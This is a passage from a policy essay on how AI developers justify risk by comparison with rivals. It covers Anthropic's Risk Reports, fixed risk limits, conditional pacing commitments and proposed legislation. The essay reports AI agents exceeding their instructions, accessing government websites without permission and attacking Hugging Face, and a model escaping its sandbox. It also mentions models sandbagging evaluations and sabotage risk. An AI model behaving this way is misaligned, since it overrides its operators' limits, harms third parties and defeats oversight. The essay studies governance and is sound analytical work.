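The third item adds the broad argument to the narrow one, because Anthropic has to explain what good it does by being at the frontier before it can justify a particular model by comparison with rivals. The February report gives an idea of the answer. It mentions discounts of 70 to 75% for nonprofits, tools that more than 10,000 scientists had actively used in the previous 28 days, safety techniques that other developers have taken up, and years of advice to policymakers on subjects like export controls. These are real benefits, but the report doesn't estimate how much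 any of them reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so a reader couldn't subtract them from a risk.

The fourth item keeps the 2024 clause's requirement that Anthropic lobby, and adds that the company must report its lobbying. This makes it harder for Anthropic to treat the industry's recklessness as something it can't change.

#### What counts as high risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines absolute risk across the industry as the risk there would be "if all AI developers had models and practices similar to ours". This differs from the total risk the public faces, which includes the risk from the least careful developers.

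Under Anthropic's definition, relaxing a safeguard can raise absolute risk even when the marginal risk is zero. In the first section's worked example, a firm could drop its biology filter at zero marginal risk because everyone it newly helped would otherwise have used a rival's model. But if every developer dropped its filter, there would be no better-protected models left, and the risk across the industry would be higher. The definition is useful because a company that relaxed enough safeguards should eventually have to call the risk high and start explaining itself.

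The definition can also make risk look lower than it is. If Anthropic is much more careful than its rivals, a world where every developer acted like Anthropic would be much safer than the real one. Anthropic could then truthfully rate absolute risk as low even though the actual total risk was alarming.

The policy also doesn't define "high". Anthropic makes that judgement itself, and if its answer is anything lower, it doesn't have to produce any of the four disclosures.

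#### Who has to agree

Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve a Risk Report and decide whether the company can go ahead. They share their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that chooses some of the directors. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

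Of these provisions, only this one gives a veto to people outside the company's management. The trustees' role is roughly to stop commercial pressure from overriding the company's mission, so it makes sense to give them a veto when the company's argument begins with what competitors are doing.

The disclosures apply when Anthropic relies "partly" on marginal risk, but the veto applies only when the argument plays a major role, and the policy doesn't say how to tell the difference. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include making judgement calls about how to interpret the policy. So the officer, who would otherwise approve the report with the chief executive, may also decide whether anyone else needs to approve it.

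The board can also change the rule more easily than it can use it. A decision that rests mainly on marginal risk needs the trust's approval, but the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy. The directors could in principle remove the trust's veto even if the trust objected. They would have to publish the new version and record the change, so people would probably notice.

#### What the public would see

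Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions, which it may make for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or personal privacy, or to keep dangerous information from spreading. It must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to explain it briefly. A comparison with competitors is likely to be among the more heavily redacted parts of any report, since it would include what the company knows about its own future models.

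Inside the company, at least 200 employees get the full text, and nearly all staff get a version with very little removed. An outside review is compulsory only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. It had not done so as of the August report, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should next time.

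### Whether anyone has used a clause

No company is publicly known to have invoked one of these provisions. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic have not, because both have promised to announce or report doing so. It is very weak evidence about Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which might class a model as less dangerous because of the comparison without anyone outside the company knowing.

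Anthropic's February report assesses both marginal and absolute risk but doesn't rely on the difference between them. It rates the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models as "very low but not negligible", and gives the same rating to the risk that they help someone make known chemical or biological weapons. It says both ratings hold for marginal and absolute risk. If the absolute risk is that low, Anthropic doesn't need to cite other developers' models to justify its own. The report concludes that the company's work so far passes a cost-benefit test, and adds that the section on benefits may become "more load-bearing" if the risks rise.

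Anthropic did relax one safeguard in that report, for reasons unrelated to rivals. In May 2025 it had described a system for searching past conversations for signs that people were getting round its filters. By February it had "de-emphasized" this system because the results hadn't been useful enough to make it a priority. It had made a similar change to its security standard in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard was meant to stop. It argued that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people getting round the filters, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model.

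A company can weaken its safeguards without a competitor clause, either by deciding that a measure isn't worth the trouble or by changing the rules. Mowshowitz thinks that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, Anthropic or any other frontier developer will modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects them to take precautions with a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good decisions so far about what to release.

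The closest thing to a recorded use of the 2024 clause is Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026, which relied on the kind of reasoning about rivals that the clause was meant for. Anthropic didn't invoke the clause, and couldn't easily have done so, because it conceded that the situation it feared hadn't arisen. It changed the policy for every future model instead of lowering a safeguard for one. This affected its commitments far more than relaxing a single filter would have, but a count of invocations wouldn't include it.

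### Ratings that keep the rules dormant

Anthropic's extra rules apply only when it rates industry-wide risk as high, so the reliability of its ratings matters. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the nonprofit evaluator METR found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". This finding doesn't mean that the risk was high.

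In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company also kept a model more powerful than its best public one for internal use, though it wasn't slowing development more broadly. Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026) gives eight claims in support of the new rating. They cover matters such as whether the company's models could act covertly and whether its safeguards would contain the harm if they did, but none is about competitors.

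Mowshowitz was glad that the August report covered marginal and absolute risk separately, and he would have called the risk "medium". He also points out that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" or "medium", so the conclusion inevitably rests on intuition. Raising the rating from "low" to "medium" wouldn't trigger the extra disclosures, while raising it to "high" would, but there is no agreed way to tell which rating a given set of evidence supports.

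Anthropic will have to make the judgement again in its next Risk Report, due by February 2027. The report will be the first since the company announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner notes that Anthropic was still evaluating what this implied, and that it didn't consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met the threshold by itself. That could affect whether the report needs an outside review, since the requirement applies to models that have crossed the threshold.

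If Anthropic can't meet its own recommendations for the industry when it builds a model at that level, it will have to hold the model back or explain why going ahead is justified, and the marginal risk rules were written for that explanation.

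## The case for a limit on risk that does not depend on rivals

Under Anthropic's rules, the company can go ahead at a high level of risk if it explains itself well enough. Some critics think that above a certain level of risk, no explanation based on other companies should count. Under their limit, a developer that can't stay below that level would have to stop, even if all its rivals carried on.

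Their argument starts with the people who bear the risk. Fischhoff's driver accepts some chance of a crash to get home. Hardly anyone who would die in an engineered epidemic has agreed to let an AI company risk causing one. If a second company takes the same risk, it wrongs those people too, and the first company still doesn't have their permission. This reasoning can't rule out every risk to strangers, since the driver also endangers pedestrians. They argue that some risks are too large to impose on people without their consent, and that this limit doesn't depend on what competitors are doing.

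Apart from its clause about competitors, Anthropic's promise before February 2026 had roughly this form. So did the commitments that leading developers made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

### Two careless laboratories

David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, founded Evitable, a non-profit that raises awareness of AI's dangers. In a post called *Marginal risk is BS*, he imagines a laboratory that does gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new and sometimes more dangerous abilities. Its security is so bad that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic every month. Its staff then learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger thinks it obvious that this doesn't make their work acceptable.

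He's right, but a defender of marginal risk can agree with him. A 1% monthly chance comes to about 11% over a year, and with both laboratories running, the chance of at least one pandemic is about 21%. Closing either laboratory would nearly halve the danger, so its marginal risk is almost as large as its absolute risk. The example is a good answer to the excuse that others are just as bad, but not to the excuse that others would do the same work instead, because the second laboratory doesn't take over the first one's experiments when the first one closes.

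More generally, Krueger grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a good excuse, but he doubts that many people would accept it from someone putting everybody's life at risk. People whose conduct kills others can't usually defend themselves by pointing to someone equally reckless, and he sees no reason to make an exception for AI companies.

He is most worried about what happens when the excuse becomes normal. Developers ought to be agreeing among themselves not to build AI that poses an unacceptable risk. If every company instead takes the others' recklessness as given and asks only how much it would add, they may all behave reasonably by that standard and still leave the world with a risk that nobody should accept. (Krueger also argues that a company could get there through a series of small steps.)

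A commenter replied that Krueger had missed the point. The commenter wrote that people who work on advanced AI think they are improving the odds of a good future, and don't defend themselves by saying that they add only a little harm. Krueger answered that he objected to the "institutionalization" of marginal risk and to the way it justifies taking unacceptable risks. He said he wasn't criticising particular people's reasons for their work.

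The commenter is describing the broad argument, and the laboratories don't refute it, since neither claims to make the other safer. But if the commenter means that nobody uses the weaker defence, that is wrong. Anthropic's 2024 clause and Kaplan's remark that stopping wouldn't help anyone both rest on the claim of adding little or no harm, rather than of doing good. Krueger's reply works best against written rules of this kind, because a company that publishes one presents this reasoning to every other company as respectable, while a private judgement that a filter has become pointless affects only that filter.

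### The chemist who would only be replaced

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the replacement excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He considered a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover pointed out that the same reasoning would excuse a hired killer, or a chief torturer for the South African police of the time, because someone else is always willing to do those jobs, yet hardly anyone would accept the excuse from them.

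It is hard to say what is wrong with the argument that a competitor would fill the gap, though, particularly for a consequentialist, who judges an act by its results. Shelly Kagan (2011) describes the general problem, in which the results are bad if enough people do a certain thing, yet it seems to make no difference whether any particular person does it. Ten developers could each be right that a competitor would replace them if they left, and together still cause a disaster.

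Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, had already used a case like Glover's to attack the idea that only results matter. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He has small children, is in poor health and can't find work, and his wife's job is straining the family. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who would speed up the research, which is partly why he wants George to have it.

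Utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total happiness, seems to require George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought this was wrong. He blamed a doctrine he called negative responsibility, which makes people just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that view, it matters whether George or his keener rival does the research only if the results differ. But George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the convictions around which he has built his life. If he has to drop it whenever someone else's ambitions change which choice has the best results, other people's plans determine what he does. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant a person's ability to act from his own deepest commitments.

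Williams didn't think that integrity always outweighs other considerations. In his other example, Jim comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. Williams thought that Jim probably should, but insisted that Jim wouldn't be the killer if he refused. The captain would be lying if he said Jim had left him no alternative. In the same way, a developer that quits doesn't force its rivals to build the model it gave up, however confidently it predicts that they will.

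Whether a frontier developer is more like George or Jim matters a good deal. It resembles Jim in the number of lives at stake, but differs from him in two ways. Jim knows almost exactly what will happen if he accepts, while nobody has promised a developer that its rivals will behave better if it stays in the race. The captives are also begging Jim to accept, whereas most of the people a developer endangers haven't been asked.

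Integrity is also an awkward basis for a limit on companies. A company has no life to build around a conviction, and if Anthropic has a founding conviction, it is that a careful developer should be at the frontier. Individual employees can refuse for George's reasons, but the public has less cause to care about those reasons. Williams remarks that the captives rightly have no interest in Jim's integrity. The argument that a company may not endanger people is better based on their lack of consent than on the company's character.

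### What a consequentialist would say to the chemist

Glover thought that Williams's approach could become self-indulgent. He discusses a principle he takes from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover objects that if refusing makes the outcome worse, the person who refuses avoids doing the wrong himself while others probably suffer for it. He argues that we may admire someone for being unable to shoot a captive and still think that not shooting was the wrong decision.

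Glover doesn't readily excuse the weapons scientist, though. The fact that someone else may do the same research doesn't show that taking the job and refusing it would have equally good outcomes. If the scientist refused, he could do useful work that the other applicants might not have chosen. A refusal on principle could also make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job planning to work slowly, he would have to deceive his employer for years, and Glover doubts that people can confine that much dishonesty to one part of their lives.

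Refusals can also build on one another, in what Glover calls a spiral. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer buy it. One refusal might likewise make the next easier. But nobody can tell in advance where a spiral will start or how fast it will go, so people can easily invoke one whenever the direct effects of a refusal look disappointing.

Glover was stricter about people who make a small difference than about people who make none. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later, feeling guilty, they come back and each take one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm, however small his effect on each villager. Likewise,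 a developer that actually adds a little risk for each of eight billion people can't treat that risk as zero.

Glover accepts the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway if doing it truly adds no harm. He considers a scientist who has little influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of another job. The good that scientist would do by refusing may not outweigh the hardship. But Glover also says that a refusal by someone as prominent as the philosopher Bertrand Russell could matter enormously. A leading AI company's influence is far closer to Russell's than to the scientist's. Bernard Williams set aside the effect of George the chemist's example on others partly because George wasn't a public figure, a reason that doesn't apply to frontier developers.

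Glover adds that even when the excuse is sound, people sometimes shouldn't publicise it, because others will misuse it. So a consequentialist can agree with Krueger that making the excuse official is dangerous. A company might occasionally be right to relax a safeguard because of a rival, but publishing a clause that allows this might still do more harm than good. Keeping such exceptions secret would be a poor remedy, though, because outsiders couldn't check whether the company had used them honestly.

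### Limits need estimates

A fixed limit is of little use if nobody can tell whether a developer has passed it. Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined this problem in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, but the views are their own. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as of early 2025. No company gave a figure for the risk it would accept after applying its safeguards, or described how it would produce one.

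The confidence that Collman and colleagues object to is mostly implicit. The companies listed the dangers they could foresee, tested for them, and then wrote as though a model that passed the tests was safe. But a test can show much more reliably that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, especially if the model can deliberately underperform. Collman and colleagues compare the task to crossing a minefield. The companies were trying to avoid the mines they could detect, and some were getting better at detecting them, but they had made almost no allowance for the rest.

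Collman and colleagues cite Anthropic's treatment of highly persuasive AI as one example. The company acknowledged that persuasion could be dangerous but left it out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the risk well enough. In the same policy, it promised to make a compelling case that no danger it had left unexamined posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues would have accepted an argument that the risk from persuasion was below some stated percentage, but not ignorance as a reason for leaving it out.

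They want developers to publish risk estimates even if these are guesses, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% chance. They note that NASA frequently publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt. They also criticise the broad argument, saying that at the time they knew of no published analysis in which Anthropic weighed the risk it was creating against the risk it claimed to be reducing. In their view, a developer should either stop or state explicitly why continuing is worth it on balance.

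That last demand is more lenient than a fixed limit, because a company could in principle meet it by showing that its rivals would do worse. Anthropic's Risk Reports now partly meet it, though without numbers.

Advocates of marginal risk treat the lack of good data on absolute risk as a reason to compare models with one another, while Collman and colleagues treat it as a reason for caution. They argue that if developers understand the dangers poorly, an honest assessment will show a wide range of uncertainty. That uncertainty makes the burden of proof more important than the exact limit. In Karnofsky's grey zone, where a developer can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous, the developer must stop if it has to prove safety, but may continue if its critics have to prove danger.

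A numerical limit could also tempt a company to produce whatever risk estimate would keep it under the limit. Collman and colleagues think developers already have strong incentives to avoid honest assessments, and Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic under its old promise supports this view. A fixed limit therefore probably needs someone outside the company to make the estimate, or at least check it.

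### If a less careful developer gets there anyway

A fixed limit is hardest to defend when it seems to make everyone less safe. Suppose a careful developer reaches its limit and stops, and eight months later a careless rival finishes a model with the same abilities and weaker safeguards. In the first section's worked example, total risk was 9 points with the careful firm and 10 without it. A limit that forced the firm to quit would then expose the public to an extra point of risk, even though the limit was meant to protect them.

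Joe Carlsmith comes close to accepting both sides of this case. He spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, much of it writing about the dangers of AI, before moving to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify it. The only viable justification he can see for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might build it instead.

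He still doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down unilaterally. His best guess is that the company does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. One reader replied that the essay sounded like a full justification for not taking the job, and asked why he didn't work toward an international treaty instead.

Carlsmith's position is consistent if a company may do something the law should forbid, as long as the law doesn't yet forbid it. Similarly, many people think taxes should be higher without sending the government extra money. But the comparison is much weaker when the company is endangering other people's lives. Someone who believes in a fixed limit would say the missing law makes no moral difference, because parliament's delay doesn't mean the public has consented to the risk.

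Defenders of a limit can follow Bernard Williams and say that a careless rival, not the careful company, is responsible for the model the rival builds. This is true, but it only settles whom to blame and does not reduce the harm to the people who die because of that model.

They can also question the story. Williams stipulated that George's rival would take the job, whereas a developer has only a forecast, often made by people who would benefit from believing it. Williams also admitted that examples like George's arbitrarily leave out other courses of action. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes one that is left out when AI development is treated as a race. People who fear that someone will build a machine that destroys humanity can try to build a safer one first, or they can try to prevent anyone from building such machines. She thinks the second approach is obvious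 enough to deserve at least some consideration.

Their best answer is that a refusal can change what others do. Suppose the law from the first section's example, which would cut total risk to 4 points, has no chance of passing while the careful firm stays in business, but has a probability *p* of passing if the firm publicly quits because the work is too dangerous. The expected total after quitting is 10 − 6*p*, which is less than the 9 points if the firm stays when *p* is greater than one in six. If the law already had a one in ten chance with the firm still operating, quitting would have to raise that to more than one in four.

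Those figures are demanding but not absurd for a company whose withdrawal would be front-page news around the world. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out alone and turn to advocacy, or to safety research that it gives away. Karnofsky, by contrast, predicts that a company that stopped without clear evidence would look alarmist. There is very little evidence about which of them is right, though Anthropic's current pause in releasing new advanced models may provide a little.

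The firm would also have to be able to afford a pause. Collman and colleagues noticed that Anthropic's original policy promised to manage the company's finances so that it could support a pause in training, and that the company later removed this promise. A developer that can't survive a pause may loosen its limit when the limit requires one.

Some people defend stopping without relying on publicity. They argue that each developer should follow the policy it would want every developer to follow, because if all of them reasoned this way, none would race. Glover was wary of this kind of argument because a nuclear power that ignored how other states would react might conclude that it ought to disarm, and then be annihilated. Carlsmith similarly objects that some companies in the race, and some that might join it, appear determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so a developer can't treat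 its own decision as a decision for them too. It could at most hope to bring along the rivals that would stop if they thought the others would.

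## The case for commitments that hold if rivals match them

In a conditional commitment, a company promises to hold back, for example by delaying a model or keeping a costly safeguard, as long as its rivals do the same. The narrow argument for judging a developer against its competitors takes their conduct as given, while a fixed limit applies whatever they do. Supporters of conditional commitments think that rivals' conduct depends partly on what they expect from one another, and that a careful developer should therefore try to change those expectations.

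### Two firms, four outcomes

Suppose two firms each decide whether to race or hold back. Each cell in the table gives the first firm's score, then its rival's. The scores are hypothetical, and higher is better. They cover everything a firm cares about, including profit, influence and avoiding a catastrophe.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
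| **First firm races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other races. So both race and score 1, although both would have scored 3 if both had held back.

Now suppose the first firm promises to hold back if the rival does, and to race if it doesn't. If the rival believes this and knows that the first firm will quickly see what it does, the rival can no longer expect to get 4, because racing would make the first firm race too. The rival would get 3 by holding back and 1 by racing, so it holds back.

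The promise needs careful wording, because if both firms promise only to follow, neither has to hold back first and both can race without breaking their word. Either one firm has to go first or both have to start together on an agreed date. The firm that goes first risks scoring 0 until it notices that its rival hasn't followed, but it can limit that loss by starting with a short pause.

A firm that is frightened enough of the technology may need less persuading, because it might score racing ahead alone at 2 instead of 4. With these numbers, it would prefer to hold back if it thought the rival was more likely than not to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game, where the obstacle to cooperation is the players' lack of confidence in each other.

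A public statement can supply some of that confidence. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who had told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines said he signed partly because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Such knowledge would help in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma each firm would still gain by racing.

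Karnofsky has in mind developers who wouldn't want a joint slowdown at all, and neither game describes them. Such a developer would prefer both firms racing to both holding back, so a promise to hold back if its rival does offers it nothing it wants.

### Cheating and outsiders

Suppose the rival agrees to hold back but races in secret. If the first firm catches it, with probability *d*, both end up racing and the rival scores 1. Otherwise the rival scores 4. Its expected score from cheating is 4 − 3*d*, and it would score 3 by keeping the agreement, so cheating is the worse choice only if *d* is above about 33%. If winning in secret scores 10 instead of 4, *d* has to be above about 78%. A company that expects superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive advantage might well score a secret win that high.

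A firm can see a rival's product releases, but much of what it would need to check is hard to observe, including training runs and whether the rival is already using a new model to develop its successor. False alarms also do harm, because a firm that wrongly concludes its rival has cheated will start racing and provoke the rival into doing the same.

A third firm that refuses to join causes a different problem. If two leading firms each promise to hold back only as long as everyone does, the third firm's refusal releases them both. If they promise to match only each other, the third firm can catch up. With a nine-month lead, they can hold back completely for at most nine months before that happens.

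China is the outsider people usually worry about. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, points out that the need for global coordination rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake the United States. Its subtitle says that only one country can produce a frontier model. Even so, an American agreement would be enough only if the slowdown needed for safety were shorter than the country's lead, and Lifland doubts it would be.

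### Anthropic's promises about its competitors

Anthropic makes three promises of this general kind in Appendix A of its policy. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
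| There is strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it can do so |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for similar or less effort or cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

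When Anthropic is clearly ahead, it can't argue that somebody else is about to build the same thing, so it holds itself to roughly the standard it recommends for everyone. This commitment applies only while Anthropic is clearly ahead, so a careless competitor can end it by catching up.

The second promise resembles the matching strategy in the payoff table. It applies only if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards. If four of them did and a fifth didn't, the appendix wouldn't require Anthropic to delay anything. Anthropic would still have to publish its Risk Reports and keep to its other plans, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. But in the introduction to its policy, Anthropic fears a close, careless competitor, and the appendix leaves Anthropic free to proceed in that situation.

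Anthropic also isn't bound when the evidence is uncertain, because the promises require clear or strong evidence about competitors. It expects that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its judgement. A competitor could hold Anthropic to the second promise only if it and every other competitor at that level convincingly demonstrated their own safety. If they all adopted the same appendix, they could still race one another with weak safeguards without breaking their promises.

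### Amodei's three steps

By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

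He calls his proposal "pacing the frontier". It doesn't mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each company gives embedded evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed.
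2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

The first step is meant to make promises checkable, the second to get the main rivals to match one another, and the third to bring in the outsiders.

The day before the essay came out, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Within hours of the essay, Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). President Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China and, two days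 after the essay, called its premise a "sick conspiracy". This was a serious setback for Amodei's second step, parts of which he thinks need government support. By late November, though, a White House accord had recommended something similar to his first step.

Altman's reply is a small success for going first, because Anthropic made an unconditional promise and its main rival matched it the same day. But a company gives up much less by letting evaluators in than by delaying a model.

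### What the companies have held back

OpenAI had slowed down before the essay. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. A week later it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety* (Beaumont, 2026).

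Anthropic followed on November 30. It delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the main aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No particular incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees are also moving to safety work.

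Neither company made its pause conditional on what the other did. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident of additional safeguards, and Anthropic attributed its delay to its own security and alignment work. The pauses do suggest that holding back alone for a few weeks is less disastrous than the 0 in the payoff table. Anthropic's shares even rose about 8% in early trading on the day of its announcement. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and a six-week delay is a poor guide to how much a year-long one would hurt a company.

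### A speed limit in law

In Part 2, published the same day, Amodei proposes federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. His proposed law would require 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

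Olle Häggström, a longtime critic of the race to superintelligence, finds the voluntary version pitiful. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, would come between the start of full recursive self-improvement and dangerous levels of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to about one to one and a half years, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are generous, because a company could keep using its older models for research during each wait.

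The difference between 14 days and 60 or 90 gives a rough idea of how much restraint Anthropic will accept alone and how much it wants only if its rivals are bound too. A law could solve the problem of who goes first, since it would apply to every American developer on the same day. It could also punish cheating, though regulators would still have to detect the violations. The law wouldn't bind developers in China.

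A private agreement between the companies to delay new models could also appear to violate American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation is clearly beneficial. He wants policy to make room for such cooperation without abandoning the core principles of competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Legislation that set the pace directly would largely avoid this dispute, because the companies wouldn't need to make an agreement with one another.

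Hours after Part 2, OpenAI made its own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment. The limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grows, which Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

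His suspicion is reasonable until someone sets the first limit, because a company can't match or break a promise that has no number in it. Leicht (2026) supports pacing in principle but makes the same complaint about it in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, that nobody knows what it means or how it would work in practice. Anthropic's 14-day wait is at least definite, although the company decides which models advance the frontier and therefore when the wait applies.

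### Who should set the pace

Karpf thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation at all. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors and can impose draconian fines. He expects monitoring without that power to end up like the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company it audited before Enron collapsed.

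This is a strong objection to voluntary matching. If each company pays for its own monitoring and can end it, the chance of catching a cheat may be far below what the calculation above requires, and rivals would have little reason to trust one another's promises. The objection is weaker against the legislation in Part 2, which the state would enforce. Karpf wrote before Part 2 appeared, but he had already objected that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic does anyway. That complaint doesn't apply to the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, which is several times longer than the one Anthropic has adopted.

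Mowshowitz agrees with more of the legislative plan. He strongly supports Amodei's position that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that people should still be able to sue companies that comply with it for harm caused by carelessness. He would let federal law override state law on matters such as deepfakes and content labelling, but not on frontier safety. He considers liability vital but insufficient, because companies' incentives differ from the public's interest.

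His main doubt is still whether Anthropic's level of care would be enough for superintelligence. If it wouldn't, a law holding every company to that level could remove the pressure to cut corners but still leave them all building something they couldn't control.

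## How the choice of baseline changes the result

Any rule about how much risk a developer may add, whether a company or a legislature writes it, needs a baseline. Developers and researchers use at least six, and the same model can look alarming against one and harmless against another.

### Six baselines

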